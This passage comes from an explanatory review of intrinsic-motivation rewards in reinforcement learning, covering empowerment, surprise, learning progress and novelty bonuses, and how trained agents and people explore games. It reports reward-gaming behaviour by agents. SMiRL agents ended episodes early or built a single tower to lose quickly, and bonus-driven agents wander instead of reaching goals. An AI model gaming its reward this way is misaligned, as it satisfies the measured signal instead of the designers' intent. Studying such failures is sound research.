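A is the action, O is the later observation, and the entropy H is the average surprise. I(A; O) is their *mutual information*, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing the action. If an agent at the front of the machine presses each button half the time, there are eight equally likely combinations of colour and digit, so H(O) is 3 bits. Once the button is known, only the digit is uncertain, which leaves 2 bits. I(A; O) is the difference, 1 bit, which comes from the colour. At the window, no action changes the view, so empowerment is zero if we ignore the option of walking back to the front.

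| Event | Surprise | Learning progress | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First press of a button | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Thousandth press | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| First look at the switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Second look | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise or empowerment should therefore stay at the buttons, while one rewarded for learning progress or information gain should look at the switch and then leave, because it has nothing more to learn from the machine.

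Surprise and learning progress are more closely related than the table suggests. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) derives both as approximations to the gap between the game's true probabilities and the model's. On average, surprise equals this gap plus the game's own randomness. The switch has a gap of 1 bit and no randomness, while the digits have no gap and 2 bits of randomness. Surprise is therefore a reasonable substitute for the gap in a game with little randomness, and in that paper it worked well on a wide range of tasks.

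### Learning-progress monitoring

The obvious way to measure improvement is to keep the previous version of the model and compare both versions on each new screen. *Learning-progress monitoring*, the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes, trains a second network instead. One network, the dynamics model, predicts the next screen, and the program records the logarithm of its mean squared error. The other network, the error model, learns from the errors of the dynamics model's previous version. It estimates how large that version's error would be, on average, for the present screen and action. The reward is

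i = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

Suppose the previous version of the model typically had an error of 8 when the hero opened a door, and the current version has an error of 2. The reward is ln 8 − ln 2, or 1.39. For a television showing static, the typical error might be 100 both before and after the update, so the average reward is zero. The reward for a single frame is still slightly above or below zero, but these differences cancel out over time.

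The paper also proves that, if the noise is Gaussian and some further assumptions hold, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. It calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which is too strong, because a less informative observation can still receive a larger reward when there is only a lower bound. The proof also averages over possible models, while the program averages over recorded steps of play. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

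One experiment used Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent reached. A noisy version added a control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

| Bonus | Regions reached without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 77% | 67% |
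| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 91% | 13% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 46% | 28% |

Noise reduced exploration least for learning-progress monitoring, but without noise four of the six other methods in the full comparison reached more regions. With noise, its lead over disagreement among models is small compared with the variation between its five runs. The clearest result is that prediction error with inverse-dynamics features performed far worse with noise. The agent causes the noise itself in this test, as it did when it could change the channel on a television.

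The Atari tests likewise gave agents two extra actions in Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down. These actions did nothing in the game but replaced the screen with a random photograph. With the photographs added, the agent with learning-progress monitoring scored 3.9 percent lower in Space Invaders, 4.7 percent lower in Up'n Down and slightly higher in Ms. Pac-Man. It had the best score in four of the six combinations of game and condition. The best agent in ordinary Space Invaders, which used a bonus based on distances between states, lost its entire score when the photographs were added.

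In a three-room maze with no reward except the bonus, learning-progress monitoring explored more than the other methods when one wall flickered at random or when standing idle brought up a photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states in the episode explored slightly more. In a MiniGrid task where curiosity can lead the agent into deadly lava, learning-progress monitoring did about as well as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), so ignoring noise does not in itself make an agent more careful. Both did much better than the other methods.

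### Empowerment as a measure of open options

In a game without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. A hero walled into a single square has an empowerment of zero. On an open floor where each square looks different, the hero can reach four squares in one move, which gives an empowerment of 2 bits. In two moves it can reach nine squares, including its starting square, which gives 3.2 bits.

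Rewarding empowerment gives the agent a reason to survive, because a dead hero can't affect anything. It also favours open spaces over dead ends, and a hero with a key over one without. But it may not lead the agent to use the key. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment measures what the agent could change, not what it does change. A hero with a key can open a locked chest, but doing so uses up both the key and the option. The agent may then earn the most reward by keeping the key and never using it, like the agent that was rewarded for every step it held the key.

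*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that the agent must also be able to see its influence. A lever that opens a door three rooms away adds nothing to one-step empowerment, because the agent sees the same picture whether or not it pulls the lever.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. With ten actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are 10 billion possible action sequences from every state. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as too slow for a robot to use while operating, let alone for a large game. Researchers therefore rely on approximations, often with neural networks.

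### Rewarding the familiar

A simpler way to encourage control is to reward the agent for avoiding surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave their agent the reward

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of the new state s according to a model of the states seen so far in the episode. The more familiar the state, the higher the reward.

In Tetris, where falling pieces pile up unless the player completes rows, the model records how often each square has been full. Suppose a square near the top has been full 5 percent of the time. Leaving it empty earns ln 0.95, or −0.05, and filling it earns ln 0.05, or −3.0. Pieces keep arriving whatever the agent does, so it can keep the board familiar only by clearing rows. After training, the agent played almost perfectly on a small board and never lost, though it received no reward for clearing rows or surviving. Agents rewarded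 for prediction error or RND's novelty did worse over time because they built ever more varied piles. In a Doom scenario, the agent that avoided surprise learned to dodge fireballs.

Rewarding familiarity led agents to survive partly because of how they were trained. Berseth and colleagues report in an appendix that their Doom agent at first ended each episode as soon as it could, which returned it to the familiar start, so they had to make it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent stacked its pieces in a single tower to finish early. The reward partly explains this, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a shorter game collects fewer penalties. The agent learned to survive only after the researchers removed the benefit of losing early by letting the episode continue on a fresh board after each loss.

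Rewarding familiarity also works poorly in quiet environments. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) put the same kind of agent in a small building where some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. The agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall, which researchers call the *dark-room problem*. In several games, it hid from enemies instead of fighting them.

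In Freeway, a road-crossing game, an agent can avoid cars either by dodging them as it crosses or by never leaving the pavement. Fickinger and colleagues found that Freeway was the agent's best game, and they explained that avoiding surprise there means avoiding cars. But a surprise-avoiding agent that Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) trained for *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* scored zero in the Atari version.

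Berseth and colleagues suggest predicting which outcome to expect by comparing the disorder that different agents experience. In Tetris, the estimated entropy was 17.1 for random play, 18.6 for an agent with RND, and 5.2 for the agent that avoided surprise. Left alone, the game becomes disordered, and preventing that takes skill. In the shooting game Berzerk, the figures were 180, 197 and 177, so keeping surprise low took little more than random play.

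Hugessen and colleagues built this comparison into the agent. At the start of each episode, their program chooses whether to reward surprise or familiarity, favoring whichever has moved the entropy further from that of random play. In a static maze, the agent learned to seek surprise and found the goal, while an agent rewarded only for familiarity stood still. In Tetris, the agent learned to avoid surprise and survived. On a large map with moving butterflies, it again chose familiarity and caught more than half of them, since a caught butterfly stops moving. But on a small map, it chose surprise and avoided the butterflies. The direction in which the agent can change surprise more is not necessarily the one the designer would prefer.

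The two rewards can also work together. In a haunted house where enemies chase the agent, the only calm room lies behind doors that move each episode. An agent rewarded for familiarity did not explore enough to find the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a count bonus, the agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise at first but much less later.

### The alarm and the inspection

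The experiments so far show what agents did after a certain amount of training. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) instead ask what an agent would find out if it maximised each reward perfectly.

Their main example is a machine whose alarm either never rings or rings once, after a delay unknown to the agent. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes. *Inspection* immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then the display goes dark. *Play* does not reveal this, but the display stays on and, at every second step, shows a digit that the agent selects with its buttons, in one of two colours chosen at random. In both modes, the agent hears whether the alarm is ringing at the steps in between.

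Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record of one could be used to fake the record of the other. Suppose a forger has the record of an agent that inspected the machine and must fake the record of an agent that played it. The forger knows the machine's rules and may toss coins, but can learn when the alarm will ring only from the inspecting agent's record. By copying the alarm's behaviour from that record and making up the coloured digits, the forger can produce fake records with exactly the same probabilities as real ones.

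An inspector writes in the first line of a diary whether the alarm will ever ring. A forger who has only the playing agent's notes can't fake this diary, because while the alarm has been silent, the notes are the same whether it will ring later or never. If the forger writes "it will ring" with probability 0.3, the forgery is wrong with probability 0.7 when the alarm is going to ring and 0.3 when it is not. Whatever probability the forger chooses, the larger of these two error probabilities is at least one half.

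Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a long enough record of A lets the forger reproduce any finite stretch of B's record. The forger must be able to do this to any required accuracy in every world the agent considers possible. If the reverse does not also hold, A explores strictly better. By this standard, inspecting explores strictly better than playing.

Several common rewards nevertheless favour playing:

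- *Counts.* Viteri and colleagues used the square-root count bonus with β at 1. After inspection, the agent sees the same blank reading almost every time. Over 100 steps it earns at most 20.6, while an agent that plays can earn at least 25. In any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total skips the inspection.
- *Surprise.* Both modes bring 2 bits at the first step. After that, the random colour adds 1 bit at every second step in play mode, which is worth about 50 bits with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The dark display adds nothing.
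- *Empowerment.* In play mode, the agent's choice of digit counts for 1 bit whenever the display is next. With one-step empowerment and the same discount factor, this too is worth about 50 bits more than inspecting.

The agent already knows how the display works, so it earns this reward without discovering anything. In separate worlds with three to five states, Viteri and colleagues find similar failures when agents are rewarded for varying their actions, visiting states evenly, or learning skills that lead to distinguishable states.

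### Which information rewards lead to inspection

Maximising information gain leads the agent to inspect only under certain conditions. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. Its uncertainty is then 2 bits, and inspecting removes 1 bit immediately. If later rewards count for less or the run has a fixed length, every policy that maximises information gain inspects.

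Over an endless run without discounting, however, listening and inspecting both yield an average of 2 bits of information. An agent that only listens becomes more certain with each silent opportunity, and after ten it puts the probability of a later alarm at 1 in 1,025.

A reward that resembles information gain can also favour learning less in more steps. Suppose four coin tosses decide which of 16 worlds is real. One action reveals all four results at once, and another reveals three of them one by one and never the fourth. The information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 bits for the second, so the agent should choose the first. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the second action earns more. Learning one result moves half the probability from the worlds it rules out to the others, for a reward of 1, so three results earn 3. Learning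 all four at once moves 15/16 of the probability to the real world and earns only 1.875. Information gain avoids this problem because its expected total depends on how much uncertainty is removed, not on the number of steps.

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, and later gains count as much as early ones. The same is true of the Brier reward, the sum of the squared changes in the agent's probabilities. Game-playing agents usually don't meet the last condition because they discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, 2 bits gained after 100 steps are worth only 0.73 bits now, so an agent choosing between them and 1 bit now would take the 1 bit.

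They also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in any set of worlds, but no general procedure can calculate it. In a small planning study, policies chosen with a simplified version of the score reproduced other experiments better than Brier policies did in 18 of 22 cases. An earlier benchmark with criteria set in advance showed no wins over Brier, so the practical advantage is uncertain.

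### What carries over to games

The alarm result depends on a strict criterion. After ten silent opportunities, an agent is 99.9 percent sure that the alarm will never ring, but its error is still one half because the criterion must cover the world where the alarm rings next. If the criterion averaged over worlds instead, skipping the inspection would not increase the error in the long run. This is due to the alarm rather than the rewards. If the hero's first move at the machine with the hidden switch permanently committed it to either the window or the buttons, surprise and empowerment would still favour the buttons, and the agent would never learn anything about the switch, even on average.

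More importantly, the theorems describe only the policies that maximise a reward, not the training that leads to them. An agent in training plays the same game thousands of times and tries many actions it later gives up. Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every episode, so what an agent sees in one game can be useful in the next. RND's success there does not conflict with the theorems. A new room is also both unfamiliar and informative, so the agent seldom has to choose between novelty and information.

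The result matters more in games like NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for every episode. The agent can't infer much about what is behind a door from the last dungeon, so it has to look again each time. A reward for surprise may teach it not to look if it could spend that time on a part of the game that is unpredictable but uninformative. A designer could test for this by placing a hidden switch and a random display in a small generated level and counting how often the trained agent checks the switch.

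Learning progress might fail that test too, although Viteri and colleagues prove nothing about learning-progress monitoring. If a coin toss reset the switch before each episode, its position would remain as unpredictable as static to a model trained across episodes. The formula for learning progress suggests that the agent would then earn nothing for looking, because the model would not improve. Information gain about the present episode would still reward the agent for checking. Learning progress would have the same effect only if the model had a memory of the current episode and used it for later predictions.

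The empowerment result also has a narrower scope because it assumes that the agent fixes a sequence of actions in advance and that only the last observation counts. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a broader measure that lets each action depend on what has happened so far and counts the whole sequence of states. The proof does not cover this measure, although an agent would probably still prefer the display it can control.

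Even a reward that passes the criterion doesn't measure whether the information is useful. Ten hidden switches that do nothing provide 10 bits, while a single switch that shows which door leads to the exit provides 1. To make an agent look for the exit first, the designer has to reward reaching it or limit the reward to information about the exit.

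## Which rewards resemble the way people play

The experiments so far trained agents on a reward and observed what they did. Researchers can also start with a recording of play, by a person or a program, and calculate how much of each reward it would have earned. They can then see which rewards are high for people, or for agents that play like people.

### Scoring recorded play

Suppose two recordings of the dungeon game last 100 steps each. The first hero spends 25 steps in each of four rooms, while the second spends 97 steps in the entrance hall and one in each of the other three rooms. The entropy of the rooms visited increases with the number of rooms and with how evenly the hero's steps are divided among them. It is 2 bits for the first hero and 0.24 bits for the second. The calculation does not depend on what either player was trying to do.

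If the recording includes the player's actions, the same kind of counting gives estimates of information gain and empowerment. Researchers can therefore compare many rewards using one set of recordings, whereas comparing them by training requires new agents for each reward. As with a novelty bonus, researchers have to decide what counts as the same state.

### Agents compared with people in four games

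In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded seven agents in Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, for 100 million frames per agent and game. One agent acted at random and another did nothing. The other five learned with PPO from the game's reward, from random network distillation (RND) or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) alone, or from the game's reward plus one of these bonuses. All but the two ICM agents also played a Minecraft task with a reward for collecting wood, which made 26 recordings in total.

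The researchers shrank every frame to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness and treated identical results as the same image. They compared each agent's images with those in existing recordings of human players. An agent's *human similarity* was the number of different images that both the agent and the human players had seen, divided by the number that either had seen. If an agent saw eight images and a person saw six, with four in common, their similarity would be 4/10, or 0.4.

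The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with human similarity across the recordings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. The last column uses an alternative definition of similarity, meant to reflect how often each image appeared as well as whether it appeared.

| Measure | Correlation with task reward | With human similarity | With alternative similarity |
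|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 1 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Entropy, information gain and empowerment all correlated more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. Entropy and information gain also tracked human similarity better than task reward did, while empowerment did so only under the alternative definition of human similarity, not the main one. Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic rewards over task rewards for designers who want agents that behave like human players.

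The agent that did nothing accounts for much of this result. It saw very few images, so it had the lowest entropy and the lowest human similarity in every game. A single extreme case like this can create a strong correlation. The next table shows the Atari correlations with human similarity, recalculated from the study's published values with and without that agent.

| Game | Entropy, all agents | Entropy, without the idle agent | Task reward, all agents | Task reward, without the idle agent |
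|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Without the idle agent, the average correlation for entropy falls from 0.89 to 0.49, while the average for task reward barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.57. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that combined RND with the game's reward played most like a human and scored by far the most points. Among the four Minecraft agents that acted, the most human-like one had the lowest entropy. These figures are imprecise because there are so few agents per game, but they give little reason to prefer entropy to task reward as a guide to human-like play.

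The result for information gain also depends on the counting method. Matusch and colleagues counted each combination of image, action and next image only once. When they used the full counts in the same formula, the correlation with human similarity changed from 0.79 to −0.36. They also did not know what instructions the human players had received. People told to get a high score would probably see different parts of a game from people told to look around.

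### People and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unknown instructions by letting people play the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal or showing them a score. According to the 2025 preprint, the analysis covered 24 adults and 26 children aged at least 8. None of them had seen Crafter before, though 54 percent of the adults and 77 percent of the children had played Minecraft.

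For comparison, the researchers trained 13 agents on each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. One reward was for Crafter's achievements and the player's health, much as in the original game. The others were NovelD, which rewards crossing into unfamiliar territory, and APT, which rewards entropy. They measured progress mainly by the achievements each player unlocked, including how far the player got along the chain of tools. They also measured how much of the map the player visited.

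Adults made more progress than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure. The NovelD agents did about as well as the children but visited less of the map. The agents rewarded for achievements unlocked about as many per episode as the adults. The people had far less practice than the agents, about 2,700 actions on average for adults and 1,300 for children, but they started with a lifetime of experience.

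Among adults, entropy, information gain and empowerment all correlated with progress through the achievements. Among children, only entropy and empowerment did. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because children try more actions that have no effect, and each new attempt adds to information gain without unlocking anything. The preprint, which appears to cover the same players, reported no significant link between information gain and progress for adults either, so the adult result seems to depend on details of the analysis.

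Some of the correlation with progress comes from how the study defined a state. A state consisted of the object in front of the player, the player's inventory, and any gain in health, food, water or energy. A player who makes a pickaxe therefore unlocks an achievement and enters a new state at the same time. The pickaxe also gives the player more ways to change the world. Progress thus tends to raise both entropy and empowerment, whatever the player's goal.

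### Variety early and control later

In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly at the start of play and then levelled off, while empowerment kept growing steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a reward for variety may be more useful early in exploration and a reward for control later.

The curves could have these shapes even if the players' aims never changed. Entropy grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of states visited, whereas the study added up empowerment over all states. If a player discovers ten new states every minute, visits them all equally often, and gains 1 bit of empowerment in each, total empowerment rises by 10 bits every minute while entropy rises more and more slowly.

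| Minutes played | States | Entropy | Total empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 10 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 6.6 bits | 100 bits |
| 20 | 200 | 7.6 bits | 200 bits |

Between the tenth minute and the twentieth, entropy rises by only 1 bit while empowerment doubles, although the player does the same thing throughout. Average empowerment per state would be a better test of whether players turn towards control, because it would stay flat in this example.

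### What the correlations leave open

A player in Crafter who wants only a diamond still has to work through the chain of tools, and so passes through many states and gains a good deal of control. A recording of this game would score highly on entropy and empowerment even though the player pursued neither. Earlier experience could produce the same pattern, since someone who knows from Minecraft that trees provide wood for tools will probably progress faster and score higher on all the measures.

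To find out which reward people pursue, researchers need to observe choices where different rewards favour different actions. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues compared four learning algorithms as models of human behaviour, including one that seeks novelty and one that seeks information gain. These two can favour different actions in an environment with random events. People's choices also provide some evidence for empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues cite an experiment with an alchemy game in which adults tended to create elements that could take part in more reactions.

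Even if people pursue one of these quantities, an agent trained on it may not play like a person. The APT agents learned from a reward for entropy, yet they ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents. This may be because APT estimates entropy from abstract features of the game, while the study measured it from inventories and nearby objects. The study did not include an agent trained on empowerment. Such an agent might hoard keys to keep its options open, which few people would do.

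### A curiosity reward with a limit

In *Cautious Curiosity*, Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023) built a reward from George Loewenstein's psychological theory of curiosity and asked people whether the resulting agent looked human. In this theory, curiosity comes from a gap between what people know and what they want to know. Later work suggests that curiosity is strongest when the gap is moderate, because people lose interest in things that are fully familiar or completely strange.

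ICM rewards the agent in proportion to its prediction error e, however large the error is. Cautious Curiosity instead uses a threshold ψ (psi). Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward is

i = e if e ≤ ψ, and 2ψ − e if e > ψ

With a threshold of 10, an error of 4 earns a reward of 4, an error of 10 earns 10, an error of 16 earns 4, and an error of 25 earns −5. After each step, the threshold rises by the squared difference between the features of the last two screens, so the agent tolerates more surprise as it gains experience. Because the threshold never falls, fewer errors should exceed it over time, and the reward should gradually become the ordinary ICM reward.

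The researchers trained the agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with this reward and a frequent reward from the game. They then showed 100 people 15 one-minute videos, three for each kind of player, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how human the player seemed.

| Player | Median ratings of the three videos | Average time to finish (limit 400) | Average mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human players | 7, 7, 7 | 96 | 3.7 |
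| Cautious Curiosity | 7, 7, 7 | 65 | 4.0 |
| No curiosity (A3C, a standard learning algorithm) | 5, 6, 7 | 60 | 1.3 |
| ICM | 5, 6, 4.5 | 58 | 1.0 |
| Random actions | 3, 4, 3 | Never finished | Not counted |

The ratings for Cautious Curiosity did not differ significantly from those for human players or from those for the agent without curiosity (p = 0.16 in both comparisons). The differences among the players were weak overall, and failing to detect a difference does not prove that two players look alike.

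The viewers' comments suggest that the agent seemed human because it was clumsy. Mistakes were the most common reason for judging a player human (59 of 133 such comments), and Cautious Curiosity bumped into pipes and bricks much more often than ICM did. It also tended to stay on the ground, where the screens were more familiar. A designer could probably get similar ratings by adding errors to an agent's play, without any theory of curiosity. On the three other levels the researchers tried, the agent did not avoid obstacles or enemies and died near the start.

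Many viewers also wrote that a person would stop to collect coins and mushrooms or fight enemies, whereas all the agents only hurried to the end of the level.

### Thirteen agents on an island

People who play freely often invent their own goals. In the Crafter study, children who talked to themselves stated goals in 21 percent of their remarks ("I need meat!"), compared with 10 percent for adults. Children who stated goals more often unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. But this analysis included only ten children, and Lidayan and colleagues call it exploratory.

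In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents would also invent goals. They ran 13 copies of an agent for 30 hours each, without a task or score. Each had its own copy of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents used the language model Claude Opus 4.7, which read text descriptions of the island and controlled a body with commands such as jump, place and throw.

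On the island, the researchers only prompted these agents. They did not train them with a reward, so the model's weights never changed. Each agent read in a file that it was curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Every hour the island reset and the agent started a new session, but the agent kept its written notes.

The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew pictures with the cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. One tried to circle a monument by hopping between cubes without touching the ground. Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with four features of play in people and animals: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity for its own sake. A language model rated episodes for these features against examples of ordinary human play. Opus 4.7's total score was about five times that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

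The researchers then gave the agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had never seen the island. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, and the newcomers put 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. Building that many required extra cubes, which an agent could make by throwing the rock hard enough. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

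The agents kept what they had learned in their notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock technique from one agent's notes, its typical result fell from six towers to two. But another agent built taller towers after the researchers erased a false belief from its notes, which said that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead.

These results provide little evidence about which reward leads to human-like play. The agents' model had learned from human writing, which describes bowling, basketball and star signs at length, and the prompt asked for curiosity. An agent that learns Crafter from scratch has neither the writing nor the prompt to draw ideas from. The newcomers had spent no time on the island, so the experiment shows that 30 hours of experience helped, but not whether free play taught more than 30 hours of set exercises would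 have.

Because Cloos and colleagues recorded everything the agents did, researchers could calculate the entropy, information gain and empowerment of the agents' play, as in the Crafter study. If they also recorded people left alone on the same island, they could compare the two directly.

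## Adding a novelty bonus to the score

The agents on the island had no score to lose by playing their games. Most game-playing agents learn from the score and a novelty bonus together, using the reward r = e + βi, where e is the reward from the score, i is the novelty bonus and β is the bonus's weight. The bonus can draw these agents away from scoring, depending on how large it is and whether it fades.

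### When wandering is worth more than the goal

Suppose a goal worth 1 point lies ten steps away and reaching it ends the episode. The hero also earns a bonus of 0.02 for every step in the dungeon, and this bonus never fades. With γ at 0.99, walking to the goal is worth about 1.1, with 0.90 from the goal and 0.19 from the bonuses on the way. Wandering forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99), or 2, so the best policy for the combined reward never reaches the goal.

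To find the break-even bonus, compare reaching the goal now with reaching it one step later. The delay lowers the value of the goal by 1 percent, or 0.01, and brings one more bonus. Wandering is therefore the better plan whenever

bonus per step > (1 − γ) × value of the goal = 0.01

The distance to the goal doesn't affect the break-even bonus. A time limit doesn't remove the problem, because the hero would wander until it had just enough steps left to reach the goal. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the break-even bonus to 0.001. A high γ can make an agent more careful about its score, as in the dungeon where the benefit of training came late, but it also makes a steady bonus more likely to distract the agent from the goal.

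If the bonus fades, the reward for reaching the goal eventually outweighs it. With the count bonus β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a square and β is 0.1, the bonus falls to 0.01 after 100 visits. Visiting every square in a 400-square dungeon 100 times takes about 40,000 steps, so the hero could still have reason to wander for that long.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small world that produces this distraction. The agent earned 1 point for every step it spent at a spot near the top of the map. Dots were scattered along a corridor at the bottom, in new positions each episode, so they kept triggering a bonus from random network distillation (RND). Over five runs, the agent with the bonus scored lower than one that learned from points alone.

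### One learning algorithm with and without a bonus

Studies of new bonuses often change the learning algorithm or the length of training at the same time. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues kept both fixed and trained Rainbow, the successor to DQN, with several bonuses and with ordinary ε-greedy exploration. The full version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021; first appeared at a conference in 2020), covers 60 Atari games. The table gives average scores after 200 million frames in the seven games that researchers had classed as hardest to explore.

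| Game | No bonus | RND | Pseudo-counts | Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 |
| Pitfall | −5 | −2 | −7 | −36 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 |

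Every bonus helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where pseudo-counts did about as well as the newer RND. No bonus clearly raised the score in the other six games, and every bonus lowered it in Gravitar.

Across all 60 games, RND's published average score is higher than the score without a bonus in 25 games, lower in 34 and equal in one. Many of these differences are small, but RND cut the score in Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675, and every bonus lowered the score in Up'n Down by more than a third. Pseudo-counts, on the other hand, raised the score in Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028 and turned an even match in Tennis into a near-perfect win. The gains were not concentrated in the hard games, although Taïga and colleagues had hoped to find that bonuses at least improve scores there while lowering them in easy games.

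NoisyNets was the only exploration method that improved scores consistently. It adds adjustable random noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 2,435, less than half of RND's score.

### Why other studies report larger gains

The learning algorithm explains part of the difference. Without a bonus, Burda and colleagues' PPO agent scored almost nothing in Private Eye and Venture, so RND could raise its scores a great deal. Rainbow scored much higher in both games without a bonus, so a bonus had less to add. Taïga and colleagues suggest that this is because Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most instructive steps more often. It can learn a lot from one lucky visit to a treasure, whereas PPO soon discards the experience and has to find the treasure again.

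Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that they left out techniques besides the bonus that had been critical to the original RND agent's results, such as separate value estimates for score and novelty. They also kept γ at 0.99, although Burda and colleagues had found that a γ of 0.999 for the score worked much better.

The choice of algorithm can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit with PPO either. Across 61 Atari games, they estimated a 0.49 probability that an agent with RND outscores one without it (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). The large gains come mostly from studies of a few games that researchers picked because exploration is hard in them. Exploration is easier in most Atari games, so a bonus can be essential in Montezuma's Revenge but not help on average.

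Even within a single game, the effect of a novelty bonus can depend on the algorithm. In James Bond, RND lowered the score of the PPO agent that Chen and colleagues trained, but it raised Rainbow's from 722 to 840.

Tuning seems to matter less. Taïga and colleagues first chose each bonus's weight to suit Montezuma's Revenge, which might have made the bonuses too strong for easier games. They then retuned the weights for pseudo-counts and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. The best weight for pseudo-counts fell to a fifth of its former value, while the best weight for RND stayed the same. Neither bonus did better on easy games outside this set.

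Longer training did little to improve results with the bonuses either. When Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, scores in most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving in Montezuma's Revenge. But they had tuned the agents for 200 million frames, and they acknowledge that tuning for a billion would probably have helped. The test also doesn't rule out gains from much longer training. Never Give Up scored thousands of points in Pitfall after 35 billion frames, though its design was also different.

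### What bonuses changed in MiniGrid

Average scores do not reveal how a bonus changes an agent's behaviour. In the small puzzles of MiniGrid, researchers can see where an agent goes. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents there for 40 million frames, five times per setting, with four kinds of intrinsic reward:

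- *State count*, the square-root count bonus.
- *ICM*, the prediction-error bonus.
- *Maximum entropy*, a reward for unpredictable choices. An agent that picks among seven actions with equal probability earns ln 7, or 1.95, per step, and one that always makes the same choice earns 0.
- *DIAYN* ("diversity is all you need"), a reward for distinct skills. The program gives the agent a skill number at the start of each episode and rewards it for reaching states from which a second network can guess the number.

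When the agents received the grid as a compact code, the state-count bonus led to the fastest learning on every map, followed by ICM. When they received it as a colour image, the program had to group similar images before counting them, and the state-count bonus did poorly on most maps. Maximum entropy suffered less because it doesn't depend on recognising states.

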